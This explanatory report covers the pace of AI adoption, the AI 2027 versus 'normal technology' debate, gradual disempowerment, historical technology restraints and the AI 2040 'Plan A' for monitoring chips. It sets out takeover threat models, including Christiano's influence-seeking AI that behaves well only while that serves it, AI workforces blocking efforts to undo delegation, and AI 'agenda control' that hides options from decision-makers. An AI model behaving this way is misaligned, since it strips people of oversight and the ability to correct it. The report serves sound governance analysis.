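National statistics show no comparable surge. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This fits slow diffusion, but it would also fit a dramatic scenario in which the burst had not yet begun.

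### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Measured by number of users, AI looks like the fastest-spreading technology ever. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, more than 800 million in October 2025 and, according to OpenAI, 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that does not show how long people use it or what for. They argued in 2025 that ChatGPT's early growth came from curious people trying it out, and noted that it took about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users. The number of users has since grown another sixfold, which undercuts that part of the argument. Their point about how people use AI has held up better. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer,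 fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day.

But OpenAI solved much of that problem with a product change. GPT-5, released in August 2025, automatically chose the kind of model for users, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. People did not have to learn anything, so some limits on adoption can disappear as soon as a company improves its product.

Estimates also depend on what a survey asks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions (*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before.

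The AI Futures Project suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people may be what they will pay for it. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026. That is strong evidence that businesses find AI useful, but weaker evidence that it increases their output. In the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on AI grew far faster than the number of pull requests.

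AI has spread fastest in software. At one company, the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written went from almost none to about 90 percent in under two years. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI labs, although people still steer most of the changes at Google.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI feels much faster than the internet did because a new AI feature reaches everyone at once. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers to get cheaper and connections to get faster, and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. With AI, people must keep deciding whether to use new features, even if they usually decide not to.

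### Could AI do its own integration work?

People had to redesign factories for electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI might reorganize a firm's work itself. If so, earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how quickly society absorbs AI.

The AI Futures Project argues that AI is already unusually easy to adopt. Hospitals had to buy the sepsis tool, have specialists install it and train doctors to use it. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing, and the hospital doesn't have to approve a purchase or even know about it.

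It also argues that the boldest adopters set the pace. After an update in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X and posted abuse for hours. Its developer briefly withdrew it, and millions of people then went back to using it.

In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter most are the AI labs, the government and the military. Banks and hospitals can lag for years without changing the outcome. The labs face little regulation and know their own tools well, so not much prevents them from immediately using new models to speed up their research. Once they had superintelligence, it could help them overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The AI Futures Project concedes that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but expects AI to help with those too.

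Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the most important limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI can write an application to a drug regulator in minutes, but officials still have to trust the evidence, and patients have to take the drug long enough for side effects to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor add that such limits should exist, because society should not let companies rapidly scale up experiments on people.

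The two sides also disagree about self-driving cars. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so the two decades spent developing self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently past AI learned from data rather than a limit on how fast AI can learn. This is a good answer to the claim that AI needs decades of experience to acquire a skill, but it does less to show that a regulator or an insurer would accept a new AI driver without a long safety record. A record of millions of miles on public roads takes time to build, however quickly the AI learns to drive.

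Law and trust can also change under pressure. A government that feared losing a war would probably waive many of its own rules, which is why the military appears on the AI Futures Project's list. These limits are weakest inside the labs and are likely to hold best in medicine, transport and other fields where mistakes kill people and rivals cannot ignore the rules.

AI companies still use people for much of this work. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and Anthropic has a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. According to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly, and the capabilities they can use remain modest.

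### Where the two camps agree

In July 2025, people from both camps met at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center in Washington, to look for strong disagreements about the near future, and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk that November, lists eleven points of agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor published it with three members of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the group together and written the first draft.

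The most important point of agreement is about "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until strong AGI exists, they expect AI to be a normal technology, with people moving to other tasks as some are automated and industries handing over work gradually. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

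*AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate once AI automates AI research, so most of the work toward strong AGI can happen inside a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the outside world, which would limit how fast it could develop. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Both camps want outside audits of the most advanced models, better protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow events. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They disagree about whether a secret intelligence explosion is likely, but both consider it dangerous because secrecy would prevent oversight.

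Some of their shared predictions have not lasted. In their statement, they predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of that year. The AI Futures Project has since shortened its forecasts sharply. OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 377 open mathematical questions, according to Mint.

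Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted their position. In their 2025 guide they wrote that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and that such self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, though they added that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement one of the four research priorities of their new institute, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. The mathematical results are consistent with this distinction, since a proof can be checked line by line.

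Kapoor and colleagues still hold that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They now emphasize how to speed that change up. They criticize both AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials, which take years, are the bottleneck, but they think the next step is to ask whether computer simulations or different regulations could make drug testing faster. If reforms like these succeed, AI will transform society sooner than the 2025 essay predicted.

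## Can gradual change take decisions away from people?

Slow adoption of AI would give people time to notice and correct mistakes. But during that time they could also hand over to AI, one decision at a time, the power they would need to make those corrections. In a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit and co-authors call this gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. It does not require a coup or an AI that tries to seize power.

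### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit and co-authors begin with why institutions serve people. Laws and good intentions are part of the reason, but institutions also need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its population badly enough risks strikes, emigration and mutiny.

They then assume that AI will become better and cheaper than people at almost every kind of work, so institutions can do without the people they used to depend on. This requires very capable AI, but not an intelligence explosion. With weaker systems, people who lose one kind of work can move to another, and institutions still need them.

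Competition gives firms and governments a reason to replace people. A firm that keeps its staff after its rivals have automated loses customers, and a country that relies on slower human officials may fall behind its neighbors. Managers and ministers can therefore each make a reasonable choice and together produce a result that nobody chose.

The remaining premise is that losses in one area weaken people's defenses in others. Voters could use the state to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from automation would have growing wealth to spend on influencing the state and public opinion, while voters would have less and less.

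### A hammer factory and its government

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explains the idea with a fictional hammer company. A technology firm starts selling robots that make hammers far faster than people can, and AI agents that can run the business side.

Suppose a company's owner buys AI agents because a competitor would otherwise undersell the company. At first the managers check every order and contract the agents propose. As the agents prove reliable, checking becomes the slowest and most expensive step, so the owner has the managers check only a sample, and later only the largest contracts.

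The workers who lost their jobs stop paying income tax and start drawing benefits. The government makes up the difference by taxing the companies that own the AI, which is humane because it funds the benefits. But the treasury now depends on a few companies instead of millions of workers. When those companies ask for weaker rules, ministers have a strong financial reason to agree, and the former workers can't strike in protest. Officials receive more benefit claims than they can read, so they let AI decide most of them and draft the new rules. People still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on AI for revenue, for advice and to carry out decisions.

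*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares governments that no longer depend on workers with oil states, which live on oil income and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It says most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, which is closer to what gradual disempowerment predicts. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the order of events seems to matter. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop depending on workers.

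Kulveit's co-authors collect possible early signs in their *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*. One is Diella, an AI system that Albania's government built with Microsoft and appointed as a minister in 2025. It began as a chatbot that helped citizens use online services. The title of minister is weak evidence by itself, because disempowerment depends on which decisions officials stop making.

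### Christiano's slow failure

Paul Christiano, who defended a soft takeoff against Yudkowsky, had earlier described a slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected machine learning to help people much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are not. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find the one that wins a person's vote, but it can't test in the same way whether that vote would help create the society the person wants. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a powerful system optimizing only for that number may well discourage reports.

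People would fix bad measures for a while, until the system became too complicated to understand. Christiano doubted that there would be a point when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and experts would have real arguments about whether the new situation was worse than ordinary lobbying and corruption. Countries that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

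Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and added a second part that ends with a "bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so increased their influence. Eventually people would depend on automation so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could then trigger such a failure. He also saw a drawback to competent management, because people who stop every small failure early may never see a medium-sized one that would have alarmed them into a larger response.

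Both parts of Christiano's account depend on AI that pursues something other than what people want. Kulveit argues more broadly that people could lose their influence even if AI systems did roughly what their developers intended.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk involves an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence with harmful goals that can reach every important system. An accumulative risk comes from many different AI systems causing smaller harms, which add up and reinforce one another, weakening society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

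Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread to democracies. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any news source, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society less weakened by the earlier changes might have survived the blackout.

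This path is gradual for years and dramatic at the end, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their influence over civilization's direction. The paper counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

### Would owners and voters let it happen?

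Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimates of a software intelligence explosion, thinks power is more likely to concentrate in a few people than to be lost by all humans. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Their AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax it for everyone else. This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring for the many people who own little and would depend on those taxes.

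Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a title can outlast the power it once carried. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. The example supports Kulveit's point about titles, but it also suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back.

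Davidson also thinks society can deal with much of the problem as it emerges. A slow process gives people time to understand it, and they will have better AI to help them. The heads of the leading governments and AI companies are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they could use truthful AI to learn what was coming.

A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, described why a warning might not be enough. Specialists in one system tend to assume that another system, which they know less well, will solve the problem. An economist may count on the state, for example, and a political scientist on the market.

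Waiting could also make a reversal harder. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that delegating work to AI is like hiring 100 billion employees. Once they do most of the world's work, people have no other way to get it done, and the AI workforce could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. Davidson's plan to respond later therefore works only if people keep the ability to respond.

#### AI on the user's side

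AI might instead make ordinary people more powerful. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, as a lawyer and a policy analyst would. He also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI were wiser and better motivated than people.

Kulveit asks whose interests a government's AI would serve. If it served the state as an institution, elected leaders might do little more than approve its proposals. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and many citizens and officials would resist.

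Davidson raised a further difficulty while trying to build the strongest case against his own view. Customers may prefer an AI that flatters them, so companies might stop selling one that gives unwelcome warnings. He found this more convincing than he had expected. Still, he guessed that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

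*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, connects individual use to the larger scenario. Teams of people and AI may produce work that expresses values the people would not have expressed on their own. If those teams are also more efficient than people working alone, they will outcompete them, and a growing share of important work will move away from human values.

#### Whether people could recover

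Another commenter on Kulveit's follow-up post pointed out that institutions already support children, pensioners and others who do no paid work. So institutions don't look after people only because they need their work. A defender of the argument can answer that pensioners have relatives and fellow citizens whose work is still needed, and that there has never been a society where almost nobody's work was needed.

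Past civilizations have also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of how fast a local crisis can become global. Interconnection explains why a collapse would spread, but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Christiano's 100 billion employees are a better reason to fear a permanent collapse, though only in a world that has already delegated nearly everything.

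### Would societies stay passive?

The most thorough criticism of gradual scenarios is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress and a public that only watches it happen. One model he cites explicitly assumes that nothing but limited resources will disturb the development of AI. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both include feedback between the economy, politics and culture, but in Jedlička's reading all of it makes matters worse and none of it slows the process down.

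Jedlička expects resistance because earlier technologies provoked it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to get rules on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites. Jedlička imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

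Jedlička doubts that people everywhere would lose their influence in the same way, because political conditions differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party keeps close control over companies and public debate.

Expectations could change events too. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People who expect superintelligence may also change what happens, by acting early enough to delay or prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change caused by the expectation that a technical threshold is near.

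Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth and inevitable decline look less likely, but it does not make a good outcome much more likely. He accepts that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also concedes that a government might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Kulveit and co-authors had also considered revolt, and assumed that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Resistance is also not the same as deliberation, since a riot or a panicked ban could settle AI's course in a few weeks, which would make the scenario a dramatic one.

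### How to tell a deliberated path from a drift

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, describes three ways for AI to take over decisions. An organization can automate people out of a decision, or AI systems can in effect become members of the group that decides. The third way, which he calls agenda control, is the hardest to see. People still make the choice, but AI has selected the options, and they never learn what it left out.

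Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A low override rate could mean that people have stopped judging the cases themselves or that the AI is rarely wrong. An organization could find out which by planting 100 bad recommendations among the real ones. If reviewers catch only 5, they are approving cases without judging them. Time is easier to interpret, since an official who approves 240 cases in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each.

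| What to check | Deliberated path | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who handed over the decision | A known body, on terms it stated in advance | Nobody can say when it happened |
| Planted errors | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers approve most of them |
| Where the options come from | Staff sometimes draw up their own list and compare | Every list comes from AI |
| Taking work back | The organization has done it, or rehearses it | Nobody remembers how to do the work |
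| Public revenue | Lawmakers plan for the loss of taxes on work | The state comes to depend on a few AI owners by default |

The software company where AI took over much of the code review is a small test case, because its review figures don't show how the change came about. Managers may have chosen it, deciding which changes still needed a person and checking samples of the rest, or the company may have drifted into it because reviewers ran out of time.

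## Have societies ever chosen a technology's path before it spread?

A society that wants to steer a technology faces a problem of timing known as Collingridge's dilemma, after the British historian of science David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. Early on, changing course is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harm to choose a better one. By the time the harm is clear, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing course is hard.

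Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they take up the remedies. One remedy is to keep several technical options open, so that no single choice becomes indispensable. Another is to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, because small mistakes are easier to undo.

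*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma on about forty years of cases, finds it real but often escapable. Regulators need not wait for decades of experience with a new technology when it causes a familiar kind of harm, such as a new engine emitting pollutants that chemists already understand. The hardest cases are those in which the technology causes harm in a previously unknown way.

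*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by developing it, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Holding back now lets them stop later if what they learn is bad enough. Like a financial option, that choice has value even if they never use it.

In the five cases below, people tried to restrain a technology, though they did not all start early.

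### Recombinant DNA: the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumors in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked laboratories everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments.

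About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under safety rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required bacteria too weak to survive outside it. They also agreed to postpone a few experiments.

They made these decisions before anyone had been harmed, and scientists kept to the pause. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made a version of the rules a condition of its grants. A laboratory in San Francisco broke them in 1977 by using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the material. The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, as the feared dangers did not appear.

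Asilomar settled how the research would proceed and delayed it by less than a year. Most participants wanted to do the experiments, and they left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. A wider debate took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT in 1976. A board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied the research for months and recommended allowing it with extra precautions.

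It is hard to tell whether the scientists managed the risk well or were lucky. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, nobody could calculate the chance of a catastrophe beforehand, so the good outcome does not prove that the assessment was sound.

### Heritable gene editing

An edit to an embryo's genes passes to the resulting person's descendants. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The organizers set this norm before any harm had occurred, but they had no means of enforcing it.

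He Jiankui broke it within three years. In November 2018 it became public that he had edited embryos to make them resistant to HIV and that twin girls had already been born. A third child was born later. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

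The breach strengthened the rules in the short term. A 2020 survey of national policies by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited such pregnancies, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted them. By late 2025 nobody had announced another birth. That year, professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, but investors put about $30 million into Preventive, an American company that wants to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe. Well-funded companies will challenge the norm more than one reckless scientist did.

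### Nuclear tests and nuclear weapons

In 1946, the year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority but let the United States keep its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers draw two lessons from this. A disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible, and, as Boudreaux argues, a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

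Later agreements were more limited. In 1954 fallout from an American nuclear test sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public alarm grew. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance but could not yet reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes, so they kept testing underground for decades. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon.

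The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had international inspectors help check that countries without nuclear weapons kept their nuclear material in civilian use. In 1963, President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it now, including four that acquired it outside the treaty, so the limits have held better than he feared.

### The Montreal Protocol

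Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and later went into spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. This was the hard kind of case, in which people discover a new way a product can cause harm when it is already in use everywhere.

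In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 two dozen countries agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs. They arranged to review the science regularly, and within a few years they replaced the cut with a full phase-out. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every country eventually joined.

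In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover around the middle of this century. The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against Collingridge's claim that a technology is hard to control once it is widespread, though it came half a century too late to count as choosing a path in advance.

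### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would have every molecule reversed. Immune systems might not recognize it, most antibiotics would probably fail against it, and the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it.

Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had once hoped to build one, warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They judged that making one was at least a decade away. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports estimates of 10 to 30 years and knows of no group actively working on it, although the EU, the US and China had funded such projects, some as late as 2019.

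In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, and that in July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists discussed further rules in Singapore at the end of September. There is still no binding worldwide ban, and funding rules do not cover most private work.

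There is no agreement yet on where a ban should begin. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of mirror-image amino acids. A ban that starts too early would block such medicines, but one that starts too late would allow so much progress that a reckless person would have only the last step left to complete. A Straits Times article by writers at the National University of Singapore proposes increasing scrutiny at each stage instead of relying on a single line.

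In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against waiting for evidence of harm, because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to work openly with China, because secrecy would encourage a race. This is nearly the opposite of the Baruch Plan, under which the leading country would have kept its lead until everyone else had complied.

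The response to mirror life is the clearest attempt so far to choose a technology's path before it exists. It has lasted two years, but nobody could have built a mirror organism in that time, so we don't yet know whether the attempt will succeed.

### What the cases share

| Case | Few capable actors? | Can outsiders check? | Is there a substitute? | How strong is demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes, mostly on public grants | Partly, through funders | Yes: the same research under safer conditions | Strong, but the pause was short |
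| Heritable gene editing | No: many clinics could try | Poorly | Usually: testing embryos and choosing a healthy one | Weak so far |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes: they need costly plants | Yes for most tests and large plants | Sometimes: protection by an ally | Very strong in a few states |
| CFCs | Yes: a few large chemical firms | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes: other chemicals | Strong for refrigerators, weak for CFCs themselves |
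| Mirror life | Yes, for now | Poorly | Yes: mirror molecules | Weak |

No factor in the table is the same in every case. The availability of a substitute comes closest, since in every case most of the people asked to give something up could get much of what they wanted another way. Checking compliance matters more as demand for the technology grows. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Gene editing is just as hard to inspect, but few parents have wanted it enough to look for a clinic that would break the law.

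Human challenge trials do not fit this pattern. In these trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and deliberately infect them, which gives an answer much sooner than an ordinary trial, where researchers wait for people to catch the disease. Many teams could have run one for COVID-19 in 2020. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Yet nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

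AI Impacts attributes this to ethical norms and to the incentives of the people who grant permission. An ethics board takes the blame if a volunteer dies but gets no credit if an epidemic ends sooner. AI Impacts also doubts how strong the temptation was, because a drug company could have earned little of the money that an earlier vaccine would have saved everyone else. That explains the caution of companies better than that of governments, which were losing lives and tax revenue every week. Gatekeepers who gain nothing from a technology can apparently hold it back even when demand is strong.

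They can also block things they should allow. AI Impacts describes a loop in solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Opponents block even small experiments because nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. The early half of Collingridge's dilemma then becomes permanent, because caution prevents people from learning whether it is justified.

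### Does restraint work only on what nobody wants?

Systematic work on technological restraint is recent. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and has since reported a list of about 160 candidate cases, many still needing analysis. They include Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, radiological "death dust" and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were never built get little attention.

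Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar case, citing valuable technologies that safety or ethical concerns have slowed, such as nuclear energy and genetically modified food. In her most striking example, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

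One objection is that restraint succeeds mainly where few people wanted the technology, and it applies to some of Maas's cases. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine, but weak batteries would explain it just as well. He also lists the flying shuttle, which weavers went without for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, not because anyone restrained it. A 10-gigaton bomb would have had few military uses that smaller bombs lacked.

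Nuclear weapons programs are the best reply. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their attempts to build a bomb under American pressure, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. These governments had real reasons for wanting nuclear weapons, but these changed when an ally offered protection or threatened to withdraw it, or when a war ended. Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to accept sanctions and poverty, and they got it. Judging by these cases, restraint can overcome moderate demand but fails against the most determined states.

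Demand also depends on what people believe. Several scientists who now oppose mirror life were working toward it until their own analysis changed their minds. Grace applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, then it is worthless to them and economic pressure doesn't force anyone to build it. Her argument works only if the makers share that belief. Some of them already take the danger seriously but keep building because they expect a less careful rival to finish first if they stop.

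### Which conditions does AI meet?

Only a few actors can build frontier AI models, but open-weight models follow within months. AI development can be partly monitored because training the largest models takes big data centers. For that reason, *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a plan to gather AI chips into monitored sites. But AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant is recognizable early in its construction, whereas a data center training a dangerous model can look much like one updating a search engine.

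Many commercial uses of AI have substitutes, since a narrow or weaker system can often do the job. These substitutes are much less attractive to a government that wants general superiority over its rivals. AI differs most from the cases that went well in how much demand there is for it. Maas observes that people have found it easier to abandon projects when the payoff was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell in the meantime. AI companies sell the result of every step. AI also lacks a gatekeeper like an ethics board, which can refuse a project and gains nothing by approving it.

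AI is also hard to define. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists it with synthetic biology and nanotechnology as a label that covers many different activities, so a rule for all of them would restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. A rule for one capability would be easier to draft, as the mirror life proposals are, but developers could get around it with small changes.

None of the older restraints held completely. A laboratory broke the NIH rules, He Jiankui ignored the summit, four more countries got nuclear weapons, and factories kept making a banned CFC. The world could withstand these failures because each did limited damage. AI Impacts warns that AI may be different, because a single powerful system might endanger everyone. If so, even a restraint as successful as the one on nuclear power would not be enough.

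## Could a deliberate path hold for AI?

AI lacks several conditions that helped earlier restraints succeed, such as weak demand and good substitutes, so a deliberate path would need a restraint that works without them. The most detailed attempt to design one is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published on July 9, 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors describe "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

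Kokotajlo and his coauthors recommend Plan A and predict only what would follow if governments adopted it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it is adopted. Together, these estimates imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe. Kokotajlo still prefers it to every alternative he knows, because he thinks people will probably lose control of AI if the race continues.

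### How Plan A works

The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each expects the other to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

1. Both governments order the few companies that design AI chips, and the few factories that make them, to supply only licensed customers. Inspectors from both countries check.
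2. They look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centers that consume as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move those chips into licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can monitor what the other is doing.

In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 explains that companies stop training new models while diplomats work out the details. When training resumes, AI companies must publish their research, including their training methods and alignment techniques, though customers' conversations stay private. The two countries also set a ceiling on how capable any AI may be and raise it together.

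The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, divides the plan into stages, which the table combines with Alexander's account.

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
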